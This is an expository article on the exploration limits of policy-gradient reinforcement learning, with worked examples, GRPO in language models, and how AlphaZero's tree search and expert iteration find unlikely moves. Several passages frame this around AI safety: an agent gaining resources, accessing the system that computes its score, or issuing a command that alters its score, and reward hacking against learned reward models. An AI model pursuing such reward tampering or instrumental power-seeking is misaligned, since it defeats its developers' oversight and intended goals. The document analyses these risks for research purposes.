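# Planning, search and test-time reasoning as ways past the exploration limits of policy-gradient learning

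## Why do policy-gradient methods miss long strategies?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Policy-gradient methods are one of its main families. After the agent acts, a training program records the reward and updates the agent to make better-rewarded actions more likely. Developers use these methods to train game-playing programs, robots and, more recently, language models that solve mathematical problems. A known weakness of the methods is that they strengthen only behavior the agent has already tried. The agent may therefore never learn a strategy that takes many exact steps and earns a reward only at the last one, however large that reward is.

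Some systems also look ahead before they act. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, searches through possible continuations before each move. Its successor MuZero searches in a model of the game that it has learned from experience. Reasoning language models write long stretches of intermediate text before they answer. Whether such lookahead removes the weakness matters for AI safety, where one concern is instrumental strategies, which an agent values for what they make possible later, such as gaining resources or influence over its own score. Trial and error would seldom find the longer ones, but a system that plans might find them.

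### States, actions and rewards

At each step the agent is in a state s, such as a chess position or the text written so far. It takes an action a, receives a reward r (often zero) and moves to a new state. Its policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state, and in modern systems it is a neural network with adjustable parameters. The value of a state, V(s), is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows its policy. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. The action value, Q(s, a), is the same expected total if the agent takes action a first and then follows its policy. The advantage of an action, Q − V, is how much better it is than what the policy would do on average.

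Training looks for parameters that make the value of the starting state, s₀, as high as possible. The policy gradient is the direction of change in the parameters that raises this value fastest. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, write it as

∇V(s₀) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[ Q(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s) ]

The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the parameters that would make action a more likely in state s, and Q(s, a) is the weight on that change. E stands for an average over only the states that the current policy visits and the actions that it chooses there, which is the method's weakness. Computing this average exactly is impractical, so the training program lets the agent act many times and averages over the record. An action that never occurs in the record contributes no term, so nothing raises its probability, even if it is the best action available.

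Policy-gradient updates can also affect untried actions indirectly. Probabilities sum to one, so an update that makes a bad action rarer makes all the others a little more likely, including ones the agent has never tried. A neural network also uses the same parameters in many states, so what it learns in one state can carry over to another. Neither effect identifies which untried action is the right one.

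### A task of twenty steps

An agent faces a task of twenty steps, with four possible actions at each step. Only one of the four is right, any wrong action ends the attempt, and the only reward, of 1, comes after the twentieth right action. An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability 4⁻²⁰, or about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. At a thousand attempts a second, the first success would take about 35 years on average. Until then, every attempt scores zero, whether it fails at step 1 or step 19, so every term in the sampled gradient is zero and the policy doesn't change.

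Sampling is part of the problem, but even the exact gradient is close to zero here. The probability of success is the product of twenty probabilities, one for choosing correctly at each step. A small increase in any one of them raises the probability of success by that increase times the product of the other nineteen, which is 4⁻¹⁹, or about 4 × 10⁻¹².

The chance of success depends heavily on the starting policy. In a task of 20 steps, an agent that begins with an even chance of choosing correctly at each step succeeds about once in a million attempts. An agent that begins at 90 per cent succeeds in 12 per cent of attempts, which is often enough for ordinary training to improve the policy. Researchers use the term "coverage" for how much probability the starting policy already gives to good behaviour.

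### The vanishing gradient on a chain

Agarwal and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind. Their example is a chain of H + 2 states. The agent starts at one end and is rewarded only at the other, where it receives 1 per step for as long as it stays. In each of the H states between, one action moves the agent a step forward and the other three move it a step back. A mistake here sets the agent back only one step, whereas in the twenty-step task it ruins the whole attempt. This hardly helps, because an agent that picks the forward action less than a quarter of the time takes more than three steps back for each step forward, and its chance of crossing the chain shrinks exponentially with the length.

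Their Proposition 4.1 bounds the exact gradient, which has no sampling noise. If the forward action has a probability under 1/4 in every state, the size of the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4), while the policy's value is at least (H + 1)/8 − (H + 1)²/3^H below the best possible. The same bound applies to higher derivatives, so methods that use curvature to escape flat regions would fail too.

The proposition covers derivatives of order k only for k up to H/(40 log 2H) − 1. It therefore applies to the gradient (k = 1) only once H passes roughly 560, and to the second derivative only from about 900. For chains shorter than several hundred steps, one has to do the calculation directly, as above. At H = 600, the upper bound on the gradient is near 3 × 10⁻⁷², while the policy is at least 75 units of reward short of the best. A computer that stores probabilities to sixteen digits would register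 no change after such an update. An engineer who looked only at the gradient could not tell this policy from an optimal one, which also has a gradient near zero.

Theorists measure this difficulty with the distribution mismatch coefficient. It is the largest ratio, across all states, of the share of time the best policy spends in a state to the share the learner's own distribution gives that state. Xiao (2022), in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods*, points out that the coefficient is finite only if the learner's distribution gives some weight to every state the best policy visits. In the twenty-step task, the best policy always reaches the last decision and a random one reaches it once in 275 billion attempts, so the ratio there (leaving the discount aside) is 275 billion. Agarwal and colleagues show that on the chain, the coefficient grows at least in proportion to 4^H.

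For the simplest form of the method, Agarwal and colleagues bound the number of updates needed to get close to the best policy. The bound grows with the square of the coefficient, measured against the distribution of starting states. Xiao improves other parts of the bound but keeps the square. If training could start from a uniformly random state, the coefficient could not exceed the number of states. In the small task, it would be at most about twenty instead of 275 billion. Starting some attempts near the goal makes the agent's problem far easier.

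A proof that a policy-gradient method converges to the best policy may rest on assumptions that remove the problem of the long chain. *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves convergence for simple policies, but it assumes that every state in which a decision counts has some chance of being the starting state. The "mismatch" in its title is a different one, between the discounted state frequencies in the formula and the undiscounted ones that real training programs sample.

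The natural policy gradient, a relative of the plain method, avoids the coefficient in theory. It rescales each update so that rarely visited states count as much as common ones. Agarwal and colleagues show that, with exact values, it comes within ε of the best policy after at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, wherever the agent starts. But the update needs the true advantage of actions in states that the agent almost never reaches, and an agent that learns from its own attempts has little or no data about those states. When the values are approximate, the coefficient reappears in the error bound.

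### The same failure in language models

For a language model, the state is the question plus the text written so far, and each action adds the next word or piece of a word. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the finished answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer may run to thousands of words with one reward at the end, so the problem has the same structure as the twenty-step task on a larger scale.

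A common training algorithm here is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier methods trained a second network to estimate values. GRPO dispenses with it and compares a model's answers with one another. For each question the model writes a group of G answers, and the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

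Every word in an answer is then weighted by that answer's advantage. If one answer in a group of eight is right, the mean reward is 1/8. The right answer gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4, so the update moves the model towards the right answer and away from the rest. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when all eight are right, but in that case the model has little left to learn from the question.

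If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, a group of G answers contains both right and wrong ones with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. *DRIFT* (2026) uses this expression to identify the questions from which GRPO learns reliably. At least 80 per cent of groups are mixed when the success rate is between roughly 18 and 82 per cent, a range that corresponds to groups of eight. At a success rate of 1 per cent, only about 8 per cent of groups are mixed and so provide a learning signal, and at 0.1 per cent, fewer than 1 per cent do.

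Such questions are not rare. Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, trained small models on a set of hard mathematical problems and found that plain GRPO left about 65 per cent of them unsolved in sixteen tries. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86, across training checkpoints, between the model's performance and the share of questions for which every answer in the group was wrong. The correlation does not show which causes which, since a weaker model will fail more questions whatever the algorithm.

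Several methods address the waste without making hard questions easier to solve. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer and draws new questions until the batch is full. In a simulation with groups of eight, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) found that this filter gave the fastest learning of the three methods it compared but required 3.5 times as much sampling. Because the filter discards groups with no right answers, the hardest questions drop out of training. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes this criticism and gives hard questions more samples instead. That is sensible for a question the model solves once in a few hundred tries, but no practical amount of sampling is enough for one it solves once in a trillion.

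An all-wrong group produces no update because the group's mean score is subtracted from each score. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes scoring a right answer +1 and a wrong one −1 without reference to the group. An all-wrong group then moves the model away from the answers in it, and on average this update raises the probability that at least one of G answers is right. The benefit depends on p, however. The average update is proportional to the slope of p, which was about 4 × 10⁻¹² in the twenty-step task. Moving away from eight wrong answers spreads their probability over everything else the model might write, and nearly all of that is also wrong. The change therefore helps with questions at the edge of the model's ability but does almost nothing for a long strategy with very low coverage.

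### What softens the limit

Intermediate rewards shorten the distance between an action and its score. In the twenty-step task, a reward for reaching step ten replaces one search with a 1 in 1.1 trillion chance of success per attempt with two searches that each have about a 1 in a million chance. *DeepSeekMath* tested a form of this called process supervision, in which a second model scores each reasoning step. However, someone has to know which steps deserve credit, and a learned scorer can make errors that the model being trained learns to exploit. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI says it avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, where a model scores well in ways its designers did not intend.

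Demonstrations help by placing the agent close to the goal. If the agent receives the first seventeen of the twenty steps, it has three left to guess, and one attempt in 64 succeeds. Beliaev's method does this by giving the model the opening of a known solution. It adjusts the opening's length so that about half of the attempts succeed (the rate at which rewards within a group vary most), and shortens it to nothing by the end of training. With equal training compute, a model of 0.6 billion parameters reached 2.1 times the accuracy of plain GRPO on held-out problems with no opening provided, and one of 1.7 billion reached 1.6 times. The comparison excludes the compute for a one-off calibration.

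Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, added solved examples of other problems to half of the training prompts, then phased them out. The strongest evidence comes from Q, a programming language for financial databases that language models have rarely seen. The starting model solved none of the test problems. After training with GRPO alone, with partial credit for each test a program passed, it wrote valid Q 89 per cent of the time but solved only 5 per cent of the problems. Adding the examples to training raised that to 26 per cent. The method does not always help. With a different policy-gradient algorithm, RLOO, the examples raised scores on three puzzle tasks and lowered them on two. In both studies, the demonstrations also come from a person or another model that could already do the task or a similar one, so they teach a known strategy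 and do little to show that an agent could have found it alone.

Reinforcement learning in today's language models depends heavily on a well-informed starting policy, and coverage theory for language models is an attempt to quantify that dependence. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of DeepSeek's model trained by reinforcement learning alone, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. On a question with a 15.6 per cent success rate, a group of sixteen answers, the size DeepSeek used, contains no correct answer only about one time in fifteen. Training can also succeed from much lower rates. In experiments by Agashe and colleagues, a small model that sorted lists of words correctly 1.3 per cent of the time reached 53 per cent under GRPO without any demonstrations, though the reward also gave some credit for correct formatting.

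Deliberate exploration is the remaining remedy, and in principle the most general. Agarwal and colleagues stress that their chain is hard for policy-gradient methods but not for every algorithm. Algorithms such as E³ and R-MAX, which keep a table of what the agent has tried and steer it towards the gaps, solve the chain in a number of attempts that grows only polynomially with its length. A table is impractical when there are billions of states, so larger systems add an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states, as in work on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. A simpler method, the entropy bonus, rewards the policy for keeping its probabilities spread out. This prevents the agent from settling too early on one habit, but at full strength it produces uniformly random play, which had one chance in 1.1 trillion of succeeding. Citing earlier experiments on language models,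 Beliaev reports that entropy bonuses do not solve the problem of the all-wrong group and can make training unstable.

### Why instrumental strategies are a natural case

Policy-gradient methods have trouble finding instrumental strategies because the early steps bring no reward in themselves. An agent that first gathers resources, or gains access to the system that computes its score, benefits only if it goes on to use what it has gained, so completing half of the plan usually brings no more reward than not starting it.

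A partly completed long strategy may well earn less reward than ordinary behaviour, because its early steps take time that the agent could have spent on ordinary work. Suppose the twenty-step task is changed so that one of the wrong first actions ends the attempt with an immediate reward of 0.01. For an agent that plays at random afterwards, the right first action has an expected reward of 4⁻¹⁹, which is far less than 0.01. The gradient therefore points away from the long strategy, and every update makes the right first action rarer. That action becomes the better choice only when the agent would complete the other nineteen steps more than 1 per cent of the time, which requires it to choose correctly at each step with a probability of about 78 per cent.

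Policy-gradient methods can still find some instrumental strategies. Some are short, such as a single command that alters a score. An agent that samples enough actions will find that command, and training will reinforce it like any other rewarded action. Strategies that take many steps may also be within reach, because the length that matters here is the number of unlikely choices a strategy requires, rather than the time or words it takes. A language model has read many accounts of people who raised money or won allies before they started on their real aim, and it may give each step of such a plan a high probability from the outset. If so, the calculation with 90 per cent at each step applies, and ordinary training can find the strategy.

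## How can looking ahead find a strategy that was never tried?

An agent that learns only from its own attempts has to complete a strategy at least once before training can reinforce it. Planning removes that requirement because a planner uses a model of the world to work out where a sequence of actions would lead without carrying it out. The trial and error happens in the model, where an attempt uses only computation and a mistake does no lasting harm.

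*A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines a model by the kind of access it gives. Access to the real world is irreversible, so after each action the agent has to continue from the resulting state or, at best, go back to the start. A planner can query a model about any action in any state, in any order and as many times as it needs. A chess program, for instance, can set up a position that has never occurred in a game and examine every reply to it.

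Some models give the exact probability of every possible next state. Others, called generative models or simulators, return one randomly drawn next state per query. The survey *AI Planning* (2024) adds a richer level of access, where the planner can also exploit a structured description of the rules. Moerland and colleagues point out that more informative access is usually harder to obtain, whereas an agent gets irreversible access just by acting.

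### The twenty-step task with a model

In the twenty-step task, where any wrong action ends the attempt, an agent with a model faces a much smaller problem than one that plays at random. It chooses among four actions in each of only 20 states, so 80 queries to the model cover everything that can happen.

The planner can work back from the goal. In the last of the 20 states, one action earns the reward of 1, so the state is worth 1. In the state before it, three actions end the attempt and are worth nothing, while the fourth leads to a state worth 1 and is therefore worth γ, the discount for one step of delay. The same rule applies all the way back:

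V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ V(s′) ]

Here s′ is the state that follows action a. The starting state has a value of γ¹⁹, or about 0.83 if γ is 0.99, and the planner now has the right action for every state. At a thousand queries a second, the planning takes less than a tenth of a second, and the agent succeeds on its first attempt in the world. Searching forward from the start needs no more queries, because three of the four branches end immediately at every step.

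The maximum in this formula explains much of the difference from policy-gradient learning. A policy gradient weights the right first action by its value under the current policy, which is close to zero for an agent that plays at random. The planner calculates the value of the same action as if the best available action followed at every later step, and gets 0.83. The reward of 0.01 for a wrong first action, which turned the gradient away from the long strategy, therefore does not change the planner's choice.

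Planning also easily solves the chain that Agarwal and colleagues used to prove that gradients vanish. At H = 600, the chain has 602 states and about 2,400 state-action pairs. A single pass over these pairs, starting from the rewarded end, ranks the forward action first in every state.

### When no two paths meet

The dead ends made the task easy for the planner. In a branching version of the task, a wrong action leads to a new state instead of ending the attempt. No two sequences of actions lead to the same state, only one of the 4²⁰ final states holds the reward, and nothing along the way indicates which path leads to it.

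Even with a perfect model, a planner now has to check final states one at a time. If it never checks the same state twice, it needs about 550 billion checks on average. Random sampling, which sometimes repeats states, needs 1.1 trillion, so the model and the search together halve the number of checks.

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001) prove in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* that no search could do much better on a tree with two actions per step and a reward at one randomly chosen endpoint. Any planner that has only a simulator and must come close to the best policy needs a number of queries that grows at least in proportion to 2ᴴ, where H is the depth of the tree.

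Even a model that runs a thousand times faster than the world lets the planner search only about five steps deeper in the same time, since 4⁵ is 1,024. If the planner checked a million final states a second, it would take about six days on average to find the reward in the branching version with twenty steps, and about 18,000 years with thirty.

### Depth and the number of states

The main result of Kearns and colleagues is more encouraging, because it shows that a very large world is not in itself an obstacle to planning. It concerns worlds in which chance helps to decide what follows an action. An exhaustive planner would have to consider every possible next state, and there may be infinitely many. Their sparse sampling algorithm instead draws C next states from the simulator for each action, repeats this from each state it has drawn, and stops at depth H. It then works back to the current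 state, using averages over the samples:

V̂ₕ(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × (1/C) × Σ V̂ₕ₋₁(s′) ]

The subscript h is the number of steps left to look ahead, the sum runs over the C sampled next states, and V̂₀ is zero. A small sample may poorly represent the full range of states an action can lead to, but it can still give a good estimate of their average value, and the choice of action depends only on that average.

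With k actions, the running time grows as (kC)ᴴ. C and H depend on the discount factor, the size of the rewards and the accuracy required, but not on the number of states. The planner can ignore rewards beyond depth H because discounting makes them too small to matter.

The exponent makes the guarantee useless in practice. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a permitted loss of a tenth of the greatest possible value, the theorem's formulas give a depth of 79 and a value for (kC)ᴴ about 900 digits long. Kearns and colleagues show that drawing fewer samples at deeper levels, where errors matter less, reduces the running time to its square root, but that would still be a number about 450 digits long.

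### What a planner needs

A planner needs an adequate model and enough computation. The planner solved the version with dead ends because its model included the reward at the end and the effect of every action on the way there. A model built only from random attempts would almost certainly contain nothing about the final steps, so the planner would have no reward to work back from. The amount of computation needed depends on whether the planner can prune the search tree.

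One way to reduce the search is to merge paths that reach the same state at the same depth, so that the planner searches onward from that state only once. Kearns and colleagues note that when only N₀ states are reachable, the merged tree never grows wider than N₀. On the chain of 602 states, a planner that did not merge repeated states would face 4⁶⁰¹ action sequences of the minimum length needed to reach the reward.

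A policy prior, a network's first guess at good actions, can narrow the search instead. If it reliably reduces four candidates to two and keeps the right one, the branching version has about a million final states left to check. But as with low coverage, the planner will never find the strategy if the prior rules out the right action at even one step.

The remaining way to shorten the search is to score unfinished plans with an evaluator, so that the planner can drop the bad ones early. An evaluator that identified the right path at step ten would shorten the search as much as an intermediate reward there. If it did so at every step, the planner would again need only 80 queries. Kearns and colleagues suggest replacing the zeros at the ends of the search tree with an evaluator's estimates. The guarantee then depends on how wrong those estimates can be.

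*SoftTreeMax* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2022) uses a trained network to prune a search in Atari games. It searches up to eight steps ahead and, in the deeper searches, keeps at most 1,024 branches at each level, chosen by the network's scores. This makes computation grow linearly with depth instead of exponentially.

This kind of pruning depends on accurate scores. In the branching version, a planner with the same limit and a network that had learned nothing would make about 63,000 queries and reach 4,096 final states, giving it a 1 in 268 million chance of finding the reward. Random attempts using the same number of queries would have about a 1 in 350 million chance. An evaluator helps only if unfinished plans contain some sign of how they will turn out, as a chess position does when one side is a queen ahead.

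### Planning to act and planning to train

*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes decision-time planning, in which an agent plans from its current state to choose an action, from background planning, in which it uses planning to improve a stored policy. The simplest decision-time planners discard their calculations after choosing an action. Dyna, a classic background method, generates simulated experience from the model and trains the policy on it by ordinary reinforcement learning.

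A planner that stores its results can combine short searches into a long strategy. Suppose the planner can look only five steps ahead in the version with dead ends. A search from the start finds no reward, so a planner that keeps nothing between decisions has to guess the first fifteen steps. A background planner can instead start from the state at step 16, find the reward and store that state's value. A search from step 11 can then stop at step 16 and use the stored value, and searches from steps 6 and 1 complete the strategy in the same way. This method fails in the branching version because only one of the 4¹⁵ states at step 16 leads to the reward.

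Planning can shape training by choosing the agent's actions or by computing the targets towards which the policy is trained. MuZero uses its search for both. Hamrick and colleagues tested the two uses separately on eight tasks, with scores scaled so that an untrained policy gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100 per cent. A version limited to one step of lookahead in training reached a median of 46.7 per cent. Deeper search raised this to 68.5 per cent when used only to compute targets, and to 66.7 per cent when used only to choose actions during training. These gains could come from new strategies or from better use of familiar ones.

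Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Augmented Sampling with Early Guidance for High-Reward Discovery*, use tree search mainly to change what a generative network samples in training. The network builds objects such as molecules step by step, and their program draws each action from a mixture of the network's probabilities and probabilities based on the search's values. They report that it finds high-reward objects earlier. But if the search has found no reward on any branch, all its values are equal and its part of the mixture becomes uniform, so it adds only random exploration.

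Lookahead can also change the policy gradient. In Dalal and colleagues' system, the probability of an action depends on the network's scores at the ends of all the lookahead branches that begin with that action. An update therefore adjusts scores for states the agent never visited and actions it never took, which the ordinary gradient does only as a side effect. Their agent earned up to five times the reward of PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, in the same training time. They attribute the gain to a thousandfold reduction in the variance of the gradient, but they did not test whether the agent found strategies that PPO could not.

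### Was the lookahead necessary?

Systematic exploration can solve the version with dead ends without lookahead. Suppose an agent keeps a table with an entry for every action in every state. Each entry starts at 1, the highest possible reward, and the agent always takes an action with the highest entry. When a wrong action ends the attempt, its entry falls to 0 and the agent never repeats it. The right action leads to a state where untried actions still have entries of 1, so its own entry stays at 1, ignoring the discount. The task has 60 wrong actions, so the agent succeeds by its sixty-first attempt at the latest. An exploration bonus for untried actions has much the same effect.

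This agent has no model. E³ and R-MAX are less clear examples of exploration without planning, because they build a model from their records and plan within it. *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Strehl, Li and others, 2006), listed in the online bibliography *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, gives a more general guarantee for a learner without a model.

With a simulator, an agent can also learn the strategy without looking ahead, because policy-gradient training can start attempts from random states, some of them close to the reward. In the branching version, neither a table of untried actions nor random starting states would help much, and a planner without a good evaluator would fail too.

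The exploring agent may need up to 60 real failures, whereas the planner needs none. Lookahead is therefore better supported when a system carries out a long strategy correctly at the first opportunity, in a situation it has not met in training, than when it does so after millions of practice games. For a system with that much practice, researchers can switch off the search and check whether the trained policy still chooses the strategy. If it does, lookahead was not necessary for that choice, though it may have been necessary during training. To find out, they would have to train a second system without search, giving it as much experience and an equally thorough method of exploration.

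## How does AlphaZero's tree search come to choose an unlikely move?

AlphaZero guides its search with a single neural network. Given a board position, the network returns a probability for each legal move (the prior), which narrows the search, and an estimate of how the game will end (the value), which shortens it. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, and a trained network puts most of the probability on a few of them. An agent that followed the network alone would seldom play a move with a prior of 1 or 2 per cent, even if the move was good. The search can correct such a prior, but only if it tries the move at least once.

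### One simulation, step by step

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) starts with a tree that contains only the current position, the root, and grows it by repeated simulation. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every move during training. Each simulation has four steps.

1. Selection. The program starts at the root and follows the move with the highest score in each position, choosing for both players, until it reaches a position that it has not yet evaluated.
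2. Expansion. It adds that position to the tree, with a branch for each legal move, and stores the prior of each branch.
3. Evaluation. The network estimates the value of the new position. If the game is over there, the rules supply the result instead. Older versions of MCTS played the game out with random moves at this point, but AlphaZero does not.
4. Backup. The program returns along the path to the root. For every move on the path it adds one to the visit count and includes the new estimate in the move's average value. A position that is good for one player is bad for the other, so the estimate is reversed at every second step.

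After the last simulation, AlphaZero chooses a move by visit count. In a match it plays the move with the most visits.

Traditional chess programs use minimax instead of averaging, which values a move by the result of best play from both sides. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network better because the errors in many estimates tend to cancel out, whereas minimax can carry the largest error to the root. But averaging can make a move look too good at first if the opponent has one strong reply and thirty weak ones. The selection step also looks for the opponent's best moves, so the simulations concentrate on the strong reply and the average falls.

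### The selection rule

The score in the selection step comes from a formula known as PUCT, short for "predictor plus upper confidence bounds for trees". DeepMind published it as pseudocode, of which the programmer erenon (2018), in *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero*, posted a copy:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value of the simulations that have taken move a in position s, on a scale where 0 is a loss, 0.5 a draw and 1 a win. P(s, a) is the prior. N(s) is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and N(s, a) is the number that took move a. Everything after the plus sign is an exploration bonus, which rises slowly while the program tries other moves and falls each time it tries move a.

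The factor c sets the weight of the bonus:

c = 1.25 + ln((N(s) + 19,653) / 19,652)

Matthew Lai, one of AlphaZero's developers, posted the same constants in the forum thread *Alphazero news* (2018). At 800 simulations c is about 1.29, making c × √N(s) about 36.5, but c grows noticeably in much longer searches. Lc0 (2018), an open-source chess project modelled on AlphaZero, had kept c fixed. Its developers suspected this was why their program tended to settle on one move in long searches and never switch.

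Suppose that after 800 simulations the move with the highest network probability has 700 visits and an average value of 0.55. The table compares it with two untried moves.

| Move | Prior | Visits | Value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 60% | 700 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| Unlikely move | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Very unlikely move | 0.01% | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The unlikely move's bonus is about twelve times the favourite's, but the move still scores lower overall because the pseudocode gives an untried move a value of 0, the same as a certain loss. With these numbers, a move needs a prior of about 1.6 per cent (0.58 divided by 36.5) to be visited even once in 800 simulations.

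If the favourite's average fell to 0.30, its score would be 0.33, and the program would try the 1 per cent move next. The search therefore stays narrow unless the familiar moves lead to poor positions, so a brilliant alternative to a satisfactory favourite is harder to find than an escape from a lost position. The move with a prior of 0.01 per cent is not tried in either case, and against a favourite worth 0.55 it would not be tried until after about 1.1 million simulations.

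### What is an untried move worth?

Programmers call the value assigned to an untried move its "first play urgency", and published descriptions of AlphaZero differ on what it is. Lc0's developers concluded from the pseudocode that AlphaZero treats untried moves as lost, but Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* gives the value as 0 and describes that as a draw. The difference probably comes from the scale, since DeepMind's papers score games from −1 to 1, where 0 is a draw. But the pseudocode converts a value v into 1 − v for the opponent and has an untrained network value every position at 0.5, so its scale must run from 0 to 1, where 0 is a loss.

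If untried moves counted as draws, the 1 per cent move in the table would have a score of 0.86, and the program would have tried it long before the 800th simulation. But counting untried moves as draws can also waste much of the search. *What the FPU?* (2024), a blog post about an AlphaZero-style program for five in a row, describes searches in which hundreds of moves had only one or very few visits whenever the second player was to move. The second player is usually at a disadvantage in that game, so most moves the program tried would have scored below a draw, and every untried move would have looked better than those already tried.

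Lc0's compromise was to value an untried move at the average value of the current position, minus an amount that depends on how much of the prior probability the tried moves already cover. The untried move is then rated slightly below the tried ones, because its low prior suggests it is weaker. Each of these rules sets a different minimum prior for a move to be tried, and nothing in the game determines which rule is right.

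### How an unlikely move overtakes the favourite

A move with a prior of 2 per cent is just likely enough to be tried. Suppose the favourite again has a prior of 60 per cent and an average value of 0.55, and the other moves share the remaining 38 per cent and average 0.45. The untried move's bonus grows with the square root of the number of simulations. After about 530 simulations, of which about 450 went to the favourite, the bonus reaches 0.59. This is slightly more than the favourite's score, so the program tries the move.

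If the network values the resulting position at 0.75, the move's score rises to 1.04 (a value of 0.75 plus a bonus of 0.29), and the program selects it again. As long as the move's average value stays near 0.75, it receives all of the remaining 270 or so simulations and finishes with 34 per cent of the visits, compared with a prior of 2 per cent. The favourite still has more visits, so a program that stopped at 800 simulations and played the most visited move would miss the better one. About 180 more simulations would put the unlikely move ahead. In matches AlphaZero examined some 60,000 positions a second, so it would have completed them in a few thousandths of a second.

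A sacrifice is harder to find because the position right after it often looks bad. Suppose the network values that position at only 0.40. The bonus still brings the move's score to 0.69, enough for a second simulation, which examines the opponent's most likely reply. If that also returns 0.40, the score is 0.60, barely enough for a third simulation, which normally goes one step further to the player's own follow-up. If the follow-up shows that the sacrifice works and the simulation returns 0.60, the average rises to 0.47 and the score to 0.61, so the program continues to search the sacrifice. If the third simulation also returns 0.40, the score drops to 0.55 and the program goes back to the favourite. It may return to the sacrifice later, when the bonus has grown again.

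Such a move thus gets only three simulations at first, and they follow the continuations to which the network already assigns a high probability. The prior matters at every step of the line because PUCT applies at each position in the tree. Search can overturn a low prior with evidence from further ahead, but the prior also influences how soon and where the program looks for that evidence.

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) illustrates one of AlphaZero's searches from a game against the chess program Stockfish. It shows the tree after 100 simulations and at each tenfold increase up to a million. AlphaZero considered advancing one pawn (30. c6) but eventually advanced another (30. d5). The illustration gives values and visit counts but not priors, so it does not establish that the chosen move was unlikely.

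### How the search trains the network

AlphaZero's network starts with random parameters and learns only from games that the program plays against itself. In each position of such a game, the program runs a search for the player to move, plays a move and stores the visit counts. When the game ends, it also stores the result z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and 1 for a win. A separate training process draws positions at random from recent games and adjusts the network to reduce

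(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

together with a small penalty on large parameters. The squared term moves the network's value estimate v towards the result of the game. The sum runs over all moves and makes the network's probabilities p match π, the share of visits that each move received in the search. The next games use the updated network, so a better prior and better values guide the next searches. For chess, Silver and colleagues (2017) report 700,000 updates of 4,096 positions each, on 44 million games.

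The target for the 2 per cent move in the example is 34 per cent. If the network learned this target exactly, the program would examine the move early in its next search of that position. Training also changes the network's response to similar positions, so one discovery can raise the prior of the same idea elsewhere. The value network matters just as much for long plans. Once it has learned that a kind of position tends to lead to a win, a search can stop when it reaches such a position instead of continuing to checkmate, just as the background planner in the twenty-step task built on the stored value of step 16.

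A policy gradient learns from the move the agent played and the reward that followed, whereas AlphaZero's policy target comes from comparing the alternatives, including those it did not play. Suppose the program plays the favourite in this position and loses the game. AlphaZero's training raises the network's raw score for the 2 per cent move in proportion to the difference between target and prior, 0.34 − 0.02 = 0.32. A simple policy gradient would also raise that score after the loss, but only by 0.02 in the same units, as a side effect of making the favourite less likely. If the program had won, the policy gradient would have lowered the score by 0.02, although the move had nothing to do with the result.

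Over enough games such accidents average out, and an agent trained by policy gradient does learn from the games in which it plays the move. If the move has a probability of 2 per cent, the agent plays it in about one in fifty of the games that reach the position. Most chess positions never occur twice, so the agent depends on similar positions to get a useful number of attempts. AlphaZero gets its evidence from 270 simulated continuations of one position, before it has played the move.

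### Expert iteration

AlphaZero's training loop is an instance of a more general method that *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) calls expert iteration. The method pairs a slow expert that plans with a fast apprentice that imitates it. The apprentice plays games to produce positions, the expert searches each position, and the apprentice trains on the expert's recommendations. The improved apprentice then guides the expert's next searches. In ordinary imitation learning, the expert limits what the apprentice can achieve, but here the expert improves too. DeepMind independently developed the same method for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, using about 100,000 times as much computation.

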